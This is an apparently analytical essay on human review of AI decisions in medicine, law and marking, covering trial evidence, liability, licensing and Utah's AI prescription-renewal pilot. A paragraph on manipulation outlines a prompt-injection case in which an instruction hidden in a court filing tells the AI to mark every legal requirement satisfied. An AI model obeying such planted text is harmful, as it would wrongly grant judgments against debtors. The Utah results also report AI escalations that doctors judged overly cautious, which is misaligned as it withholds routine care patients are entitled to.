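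The chat records suggest why. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. So the physicians knew things that the model missed, but they lost more by ignoring its advice than they gained by adding their own. The size of the gap is uncertain because an AI grader marked the plans and often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it, which probably lowered the scores of physicians who write briefly.

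Compared with the 2023 diagnosis trial, the newer model clearly helped the doctors who used it. But the AI alone also improved, so a doctor with AI outperforming an unaided doctor no longer shows that the doctor adds anything to what the AI can do alone.

Pooled results are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a follow-up to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers newer experiments and a much larger sample. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier analysis found a shortfall of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown.

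#### Trials in which people did add something

Several recent experiments favour combining a human with AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and also did better than the model alone. Surprisingly, the students succeeded where experienced doctors did not. Perhaps they were more willing to take advice, but three cases are too few to tell.

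Outside medicine, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the finding may not apply to stronger models.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams given two AI answers got 81.7% of questions right, compared with about three-quarters for the better AI and just over a third for people alone. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. The people contributed mainly by choosing well between the two AI answers, which a doctor reviewing the output of a single system cannot do.

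### Legal work and marking

The clearest legal test concerns debt collection in Los Angeles. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have about four minutes to check the file against a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students had up to ten minutes per case, and half of them had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passage in the file that supported it.

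Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant alone was right 93% of the time. The assisted students did slightly better than the assistant alone on six requirements and worse on one, but these differences were not statistically significant. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and worked about 26% faster than unaided students.

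This result favours human review more than most of the medical trials do, probably because the students could check a date of last payment in seconds by reading the quoted line. But the benchmark was the majority view of three research assistants, who did not always agree, so a gap of one percentage point between the AI and the assisted students means little.

Court staff did worse than the students. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. If the alternative to AI is a rushed person, either the AI or a student with more time would do better.

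Most research on judges concerns older risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, people who see such a score predict better than people who don't, but still worse than the score alone. Judges often override the scores, and some do better than the algorithm. A court would need to identify those judges before relying on their overrides, but a clause that reserves the decision to "the judge" treats all judges alike.

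Comparable tests of teachers' work seem to be scarce, and marking is an example of why they are hard to run. Suppose two experienced examiners give an essay 62 and 68, the AI gives it 65, and the teacher changes this to 62. Whether the teacher corrected an error or created one depends on which examiner sets the standard. Researchers can average many examiners' marks, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists' assessments, but the result measures agreement with other teachers. For tutoring, pupils' later test results are a better measure, though they take months to collect and depend on pupils' motivation as well as on whether the explanations were correct.

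### Mammography with fewer readers

The largest trial of AI in a reserved task varied how many people reviewed each case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, which ran from April 2021 to December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

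*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers, those found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got the right result. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, showed that radiologists did 44% less screen reading with AI.

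The 12% drop in interval cancers could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, meaning that it raised interval cancers by less than 20%, and the result narrowly met that limit. The higher detection rate is firmer evidence that the new process was better.

The MASAI trial shows that, for many women, one radiologist with AI can replace two without it. The trial is often cited as proof that radiologists and AI work well together, but no group had AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds.

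Double reading the images of 50,000 women takes 100,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 56,000. If a radiologist must look at every image at least once, the minimum is 50,000. The Swedish process had therefore already made most of the cuts such a rule allows. Cutting much more would require leaving some images unread by any radiologist.

### Getting more out of the reviewer

The poor results partly reflect how the experiments presented the AI's answer. Usually, a person sees the answer and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this, on ten datasets, with a process in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. People who saw the AI's advice rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first choice, while the tiebreakers rejected 47%. Yet the separate process was more accurate overall, because advised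 people also stuck with their first choice when the AI was right, and the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

This illustrates the override rule. Catching a high share of the AI's errors was not enough, because the AI gave far more correct answers than wrong ones. The separate process also satisfies a final-decision clause, but it saves no labour because someone must work through every case unaided.

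Pooling independent opinions seems to work for a similar reason. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes (Max Planck Society, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). Reviewers who have already read the AI's answer are likely to share more of its mistakes.

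A simpler change is to hide the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims about which the AI was unsure. Seeing only the evidence the AI had collected raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people instead saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.

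Reviewers may also need to find out how their decisions turned out. The insurer's doctor rarely learns whether a refusal was a mistake. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' study. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people also received feedback on outcomes, and with worse results when they didn't. The pattern is tentative, but people plausibly can't learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

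### What average accuracy leaves out

A reviewer can be worth having even if average accuracy falls. Wrong refusals usually do more harm than unnecessary approvals, so the doctor who corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 50 may well have helped patients overall. For that to be true, a wrong refusal must do at least 1.7 times as much harm as an unnecessary approval. With the newer AI, where the doctor corrects six decisions and spoils 52, a wrong refusal would have to do nearly nine times as much harm. This argument for a reviewer also weakens as AI improves, but more slowly, and it can remain strong for errors that kill people.

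Wu and colleagues counted a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, and the assisted physicians still scored below the best models alone. Depending on the AI system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, mostly because the system left out something important. But a trial with 606 responses can't show whether physicians would prevent a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases.

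Another argument for human review is that people know facts the AI was not given. Agarwal and colleagues found direct evidence for this, since radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most of the language-model trials can't show this effect because doctors and AI worked from the same written case. These trials therefore underestimate how well a doctor does after examining the patient. But a reviewer at a screen doesn't meet the patient either. If the patient with the MRI request stopped physiotherapy because of severe pain and told only the family doctor, the insurer's reviewer knows no more than the AI. Giving the AI the clinical history would also remove some of the advantage that Agarwal and colleagues measured.

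Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that doctors became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while the researchers' AI system did not. This makes sense, since a doctor may see a very rare disease once in a career. Defenders of human review often argue that doctors are needed for unusual patients because an AI's training may not have covered them, but this evidence suggests the opposite for rare diseases. The study sorted cases by the rarity of the disease, so it didn't test how well doctors or AI handle patients who are unusual in other ways, such as those who refuse blood products or live hours from a hospital.

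Models that do well on average can also be inconsistent. Wu and colleagues rewrote their 100 cases 1,000 times, changing details that specialists had confirmed should make no difference to the recommendations. Every model did worse on the rewritten cases. The test did not measure whether a reviewer would notice this weakness. A doctor who sees one version of a case cannot know that the advice would have changed if the patient's history had mentioned an irrelevant operation. Comparing the AI's answers to several versions would catch this more reliably than a person reading one of them.

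Manipulation is probably the least measured of these risks. A debt buyer could hide an instruction in a court filing that tells the AI to mark every requirement as satisfied. A reviewer who reads the original filing might notice the instruction if it is visible, but one who reads only the AI's summary would not. Worledge and colleagues used real court filings and the physician trials used ordinary cases, so neither tested how well reviewers protect against deliberate attempts to deceive the system.

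### Which tasks keep an accuracy defence

The defence of human review holds longest where the reviewer almost never spoils a correct output. A lawyer who checks whether a cited judgment exists will rarely reject a real one by mistake, so f is close to zero and the check improves accuracy even if the AI invents only one citation in 1,000. Checking a payment date against a quoted line is similar. These checks are also the easiest to give to a second machine.

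A doctor who has examined the patient, a judge who has heard a witness or a teacher who has watched a pupil struggle for a month can correct an AI that works only from documents, because they know things that aren't in the documents. This advantage shrinks as more of that information is recorded, and it disappears if employers use the time AI saves to give these professionals more cases and less contact with each person.

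When the reviewer and the AI work from the same written record, such as a patient's file, the argument that a reviewer improves accuracy is already weak. In the trials above, the AI alone scored about as well as doctors using AI, or better. As the model improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and no fewer correct answers to change wrongly. Other reasons for keeping a person, such as a litigant's wish to be heard by one, don't depend on accuracy.

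The clauses mostly reserve this last kind of task for humans. Article 7 of Italy's law reserves the decision for the doctor, though overriding the AI there is most likely to do harm as AI improves. It doesn't reserve the examination of the patient, where doctors are most likely to learn something the AI doesn't know.

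## Who is liable and who gains from the rule

A patient may want a doctor to sign off on a decision even if the doctor didn't make it more accurate, because the patient can then sue the doctor, the licensing board can suspend them, and a court can make them explain the decision under oath. An assist-but-not-replace rule guarantees that someone can be held responsible in these ways in every case. This reason for requiring a person remains as AI improves, because even a very accurate system will sometimes harm someone.

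### What a signature does in law

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, usually through negligence, and that the breach caused an injury. A doctor who signs a decision clearly owes that duty. It is less clear that a software developer does when there is a human in the loop. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from NSO, an insurance provider for nurses, lists this as one of the difficulties for plaintiffs.

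A contract can also protect an AI developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A rule that reserves final decisions for professionals puts a similar term into law. Developers also gain from such a rule because they can sell a system as assistance, while the customer provides the person who is responsible for it.

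A company with enough insurance can pay an injured patient, so compensation doesn't require a human professional. Discipline and explanation are harder to transfer to a company. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, contrasts a doctor, whom regulators can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, with a licensed AI company, which they can fine or strip of its licence while software makes the decisions.

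But the value of discipline and explanation depends on what the signer did before signing. The insurer's doctor who approved the MRI refusal after two minutes could tell a court little beyond what was in the AI's summary. Fear of suspension makes professionals more careful only if their employers give them enough time.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it.

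One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

Medicine seems to work similarly. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people see that person as controlling the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the tools.

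High volume can expose the professional who signs to more claims, even when each case is safer. Suppose a professional handles 1,600 cases a year without AI and makes a harmful mistake in 2% of them, or 32 cases. If one mistake in twenty leads to a claim, the professional faces 1.6 claims a year. Now suppose the same person signs 96,000 cases a year after a one-minute review, the AI is wrong in 0.1% of them, and the reviewer catches half of its errors. That leaves 48 errors and, at the same claim rate, 2.4 claims a year, although each patient's risk has fallen from 2% to 0.05%.

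Insurance against those claims would be cheap. At €50,000 each, 2.4 claims a year would cost €120,000, or €1.25 a case. An employer could pay the premium and offer a salary high enough that someone would accept the risk to their licence. Patients would then have someone to sue, but insurance could compensate them just as well without the reviewer.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

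Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects blame by having 652 adults read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Versions of the case differed in what an AI system had found and what participants learned about its errors. The figures below come from Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

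| What the AI did when the radiologist missed the bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% |
| AI missed the bleed too | about 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it.

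A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI is therefore at much less legal risk than one who wrongly overrules it. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who ignored a warning had more reason to look again. But it also gives radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. If it flags something they consider harmless, they can order another scan at someone else's expense, or dismiss the flag and risk being blamed for overruling the AI. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that protect the doctor but add cost and anxiety for the patient.

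Telling jurors the AI's error rate helps the radiologist only while the AI is fairly unreliable. A doctor who dismisses a flag looks sensible if half of the AI's flags are false, but if only one in twenty is false, the error rate would probably help the patient's lawyer. As AI improves, disagreeing with it is likely to become legally riskier, including for a doctor who has information the system lacks.

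Patients may still benefit on average when reviewers defer to the AI, since reviewers' overrides often make results worse. But a reviewer who defers isn't giving a second opinion, so the rule then gives patients only someone to sue.

#### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In a follow-up preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how people judge liability. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of participants found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when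 the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag, according to Penn State.

This gives hospitals a legal reason to preserve independent judgement, which a final-decision clause alone doesn't provide. But reading every scan twice uses up much of the time AI is supposed to save. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh liability against efficiency for itself. The radiologist in the story was wrong both times, so the participants were rewarding diligence. The experiment doesn't show that a second reading would catch more bleeds.

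The exact percentages may not carry over to court, because these participants read a description of a case, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. According to the NSO slides, few negligent injuries become claims. Still, doctors can become cautious about disagreeing with AI without knowing the true probability of losing a case.

### The American Medical Association's liability brief

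On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the US, published a brief on liability for clinical AI. The brief assigns responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). Developers are responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the AMA objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which make the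 customer cover the vendor's losses.

In the MRI case, the doctor had the authority to overturn the refusal but little chance of finding the physiotherapy letter at the pace the insurer had set. Under the AMA's criteria, the insurer would therefore bear most of the responsibility. Holding the insurer responsible could improve review, because an employer that is liable for mistakes made under a two-minute limit has a reason to extend it.

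In November the AMA went further and called for laws that would protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. The liability protection is harder to defend than these demands, because in June the AMA's delegates had adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. If the physician must decide but isn't liable for errors in the AI's advice, the patient loses much of what the physician's signature was supposed to provide. Doctors might even reduce their legal risk by checking less, since nobody can blame them for an error they had no chance to see.

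A draft by Utah legislators would leave doctors with more of the responsibility, because the protection would not apply if a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Courts may also shift responsibility without new laws. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

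### Liability as a reason to keep people skilled

Liability can also give firms a reason to keep people who can take over when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether a firm still has such people, because the AI makes everyone's work look good. Bauer cites a study of an online labour market in which, after language models arrived, written applications almost stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job.

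A firm's promise to pay for errors can help clients judge the skill of its staff when polished output hides it. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 cases a year and its AI fails in 1% of them. Well-practised staff catch 80 of the 100 failures, and staff who have lost their skills catch 30. If the firm promises €5,000 for every error that gets through, the promise costs €100,000 a year with skilled staff and €350,000 without them. If keeping staff in practice costs €150,000 a year, it pays for itself whenever the promise is above €3,000 an error. A firm without skilled staff would lose money by copying the promise, so its size gives clients some evidence of skill.

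A legislature could use the same calculation to set liability high enough that firms keep their staff in practice, but the amount needed rises as AI improves. If the AI fails in only 0.1% of cases, skilled staff prevent five extra errors a year instead of fifty, and the firm must owe €30,000 per error for practice to pay for itself.

Another obstacle is that clients may be unable to prove every error. If they can prove only half, the firm must owe twice as much for each proven error to have the same incentive to avoid them. Under the penalty doctrine, English and American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. In Bauer's calibration, American contracts can't make up for the unproven errors. Where contracts can't do this, Bauer suggests that firms make errors easier to prove, for example by keeping logs and audit trails.

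Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, models when a voluntary promise is informative but doesn't recommend a level of liability. In the model, liability can also reveal skill without producing it. A firm might decide that paying for rare errors is cheaper than keeping people in practice.

### What licensing does to prices, access and quality

An assist-but-not-replace clause works much like an occupational licence, except that it excludes machines. Economists generally expect licensing to raise prices, because it limits who may sell a service. It can still benefit customers who can't judge the quality of what they buy, as with most diagnoses and legal advice. Hayne Leland's 1979 model of minimum quality standards shows that a standard can improve a market in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, but that a profession setting its own standard may well set it too high.

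American rules on nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced clinical training, are a close parallel to limits on AI. Some states let them prescribe without a doctor's supervision and others do not. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules raised doctors' wages and raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. It found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

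Doctors seem to be better at harder work. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared doctors and nurse practitioners in 44 emergency departments for American veterans, using variation in who was on duty. Nurse practitioners' patients had about 20% more preventable hospital admissions. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor in 38% of comparisons. So a rule that requires a doctor for everything protects patients in some tasks and wastes their money in others.

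The evidence on teachers is less favourable to licensing. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) found that a New York teacher's certification status made little difference to pupils' test scores. Teachers' results in their first two years predicted their later performance much better than certification did.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing caused an average welfare loss of 12% of the value the occupation creates for workers and consumers. Customers valued licensed services more, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices. These occupations are borderline cases for licensing, so the estimate is weak evidence about surgeons.

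Access matters more than quality for people who can't afford a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. If they can't use an AI without a lawyer, they often get no advice.

#### How much a clause adds to the price

Suppose a lawyer charges €300 for a letter that takes three hours. AI drafts the letter for €2 and the lawyer checks it in ten minutes at €100 an hour, so it costs about €19, including €17 for the check. If any lawyer may offer this service and they compete on price, clients will pay close to €19, and the clause will cost them about €17 a letter.

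Lawyers could keep the price near €300 only if other rules or habits limited competition, such as minimum fees, restrictions on advertising or a small number of licences. A clause is therefore much more valuable to a profession that already controls entry or fees. Italy's 2026 decree could help keep prices high if ministries set the new fair-pay parameters high.

### The protectionism charge and the professions' reply

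Critics accuse the professions of using safety arguments to protect their income. The Cicero Institute's model act, which would license companies to provide care through AI, requires oversight to protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". But according to the essay in Nonalgorithmic, the act's damages cap and insurance mandates serve the economic interests of AI companies.

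Some of the profession's proposals support the charge. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) asks it to develop model laws stating that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and preventing independent licences for AI "providers". The operative text sets no level of AI performance at which either ban would end. A physicians' organisation that cared only about patients would presumably want one.

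The best reply is that a doctor owes duties to the patient that an employer can't cancel, has a licence to lose and can refuse to sign. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director, kept checking files after her bosses told her to work faster, which is roughly what the licence is supposed to make possible. An insurer's AI would have no such reason to resist. The insurer decides what it optimises and could adjust it, and the patient can't check it. One fault in a widely used system may also reach every patient at once, while a bad doctor harms only their own. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports a related position from the AMA, which treats physicians' trust, judgement and ethical conduct as the foundation of care.

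This is a good argument for independent professionals with time to look at the case, but a weak one for requiring only a signature. The other Cigna doctors also held licences, and they signed refusals in batches of fifty. The argument also doesn't justify every reserved task, since an AI that a patient chooses and pays for doesn't have the insurer's conflict of interest. The AMA has moved some way towards the critics' position. Under its October framework for AI that takes over clinical functions, an AI system can earn authority through evidence.

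### Telling protection of the public from protection of jobs

Lobbying by a profession is poor evidence about a rule's effects, because rules that protect incomes can also protect patients. It is more useful to compare the harm the reserved task prevents with the task's cost. The lawyer's check on the €300 letter is worth about €17 per letter to clients if it prevents one €5,000 mistake in every 300 letters. If the AI makes such a mistake in only one letter in 1,000, even a lawyer who catches every mistake prevents only €5 of harm per letter.

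Measuring the harm requires a trial in which some cases go to AI alone and others to AI with a reviewer who has a normal workload. The clauses usually forbid using AI alone, so a regulator would have to grant an exception. Where that is impossible, researchers could compare places that change their rules at different times, as they did with nurse practitioners, and track errors and complaints as well as prices. They would also need to count the people who got no help under the stricter rule.

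A rule's text also gives some evidence of whom it serves. A legislature that wanted to protect patients or clients would have reason to limit reviewers' caseloads, require reviewers to see the original records, and let a nurse or paralegal sign if they proved as accurate as a doctor or lawyer. If a rule specifies only which profession must sign, the income it protects is much easier to identify than any harm it prevents.

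## Medical rules and the first exceptions to them

In the United States, the states decide who may practise medicine, so most rules that let AI assist but not replace clinicians are state laws. Manatt Health, a consultancy, counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care in 2025, of which 33 became law. Utah has begun promising individual companies that it won't enforce some of its rules against them.

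### Refusals, therapy and titles

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent to judge the clinical question may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. In the MRI example, the law would rule out the eye specialist. It might still allow a two-minute review, because it sets no minimum time and a reviewer could argue that the AI's summary covered the patient's history.

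Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing refusals in batches of fifty, as a former Cigna doctor described, would almost certainly breach this. A doctor who glances at each file and agrees with the AI every time is harder to catch, because they can claim to have used their own judgement.

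Both laws let AI approve a treatment without a doctor. This makes sense for insurers because they lose their own money on a wrongful approval and so have a reason to be careful, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the patient.

The therapy laws reserve therapeutic conversation for humans. Illinois's law, in force since August 2025, bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients and from making therapeutic decisions on its own. It allows administrative help, such as scheduling and billing, and "supplementary support", which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarises as tasks like keeping therapy notes or using data to track a client's progress. Supplementary support requires disclosure and the client's consent. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, so for that task the law works like a final-decision clause.

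Vermont's H.816 of 2026 also lists permitted support tasks, and a Pennsylvania bill copies the Illinois definitions almost word for word. California's SB 903, still a bill in May 2026, would forbid offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Its sponsors are the state's associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

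These laws protect therapists' jobs better than a final-decision clause protects doctors' jobs, because an hour of therapy still takes an hour of a therapist's time. They are weaker against competition from outside the profession. A company that advertises an AI therapist in Illinois breaks the law, but a person who talks to a general-purpose chatbot about their divorce every night may get something close to therapy, even though the company that runs the chatbot never offered it as therapy.

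California's other approach is to protect professional titles. The California Legislature's *AB 489*, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to use terms or letters that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care, and it lets the relevant licensing board seek an injunction. Title rules are easy to comply with, since a company can usually change the chatbot's name and introduction without changing its advice.

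### Devices that work without a doctor's reading

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed an exception to the doctor's reading long before the Utah pilots. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. No doctor needs to interpret the photographs. In the trial behind the authorisation, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified about 87% of people with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The FDA has since cleared competing products for the same task.

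The product is used to answer a single question about people already diagnosed with diabetes, and those who test positive are referred to a human. Its maker carries malpractice insurance for the software's mistakes. The FDA decides which devices a company may sell, but state law determines who may prescribe, so a company that wanted its AI to prescribe needed a state willing to make an exception.

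### Utah's contract with Doctronic

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state signs temporary agreements to suspend or soften a rule for a named company and monitors the result. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers medical chatbots and video visits. The service covered by the agreement launched in January 2026.

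Patients verify their identity and photograph their pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 drugs it covers include blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives, but also blood thinners such as apixaban, with which an unnoticed problem can be serious.

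The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title, leaves the licensing statute unchanged. Instead, the Division agrees not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows its protocol. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

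In a less noticed clause, the Division also agrees not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. Elsewhere, doctors could lose their licence for lending their name to a prescription for someone they know nothing about. Utah has in effect set terms under which a doctor may be the prescriber of record without reviewing the case.

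The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more reassuring. It states that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", and that a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. The text of the standards may be unchanged, but the state has suspended their enforcement for the named prescriber. Approving a protocol is also very different from approving a prescription, because a doctor might approve a protocol once and have their name on 50,000 renewals.

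The state's launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), contained the same tension. In it, the senator who sponsored the sandbox law called the pilot an example of "doctor, not device", a few paragraphs after the release announced that Doctronic would be the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

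#### Three phases of review

Under the original contract, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals directly and a doctor would check each one afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made it harder to move to the second phase. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will approve about 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. The state also removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

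Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So a human had authorised all of those renewals, although news reports often describe Utah as the state where AI prescribes. The initial term ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

### What the first results measure

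The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Press accounts give different agreement rates, mainly because the state's data sheet contains more than one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare also reports 97%, the share that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate.

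For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommends 720 renewals, and the first doctor agrees with about 655 of them. A second doctor looks at the other 65 and finds about 43 acceptable, leaving about 22 that neither doctor would renew without more information. The AI escalates the other 280 requests, and doctors consider about 87 of those escalations overly cautious.

The 97% is the weaker figure because the second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. That wouldn't necessarily reflect badly on the AI, because the State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

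The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. Like the doctor with the MRI request, they had little chance of noticing anything the AI had failed to ask about. The state has taken up both problems. It started an independent evaluation, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The slides list better record requirements among the changes.

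There was little evidence about refills before the launch. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating an urgent-care patient is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

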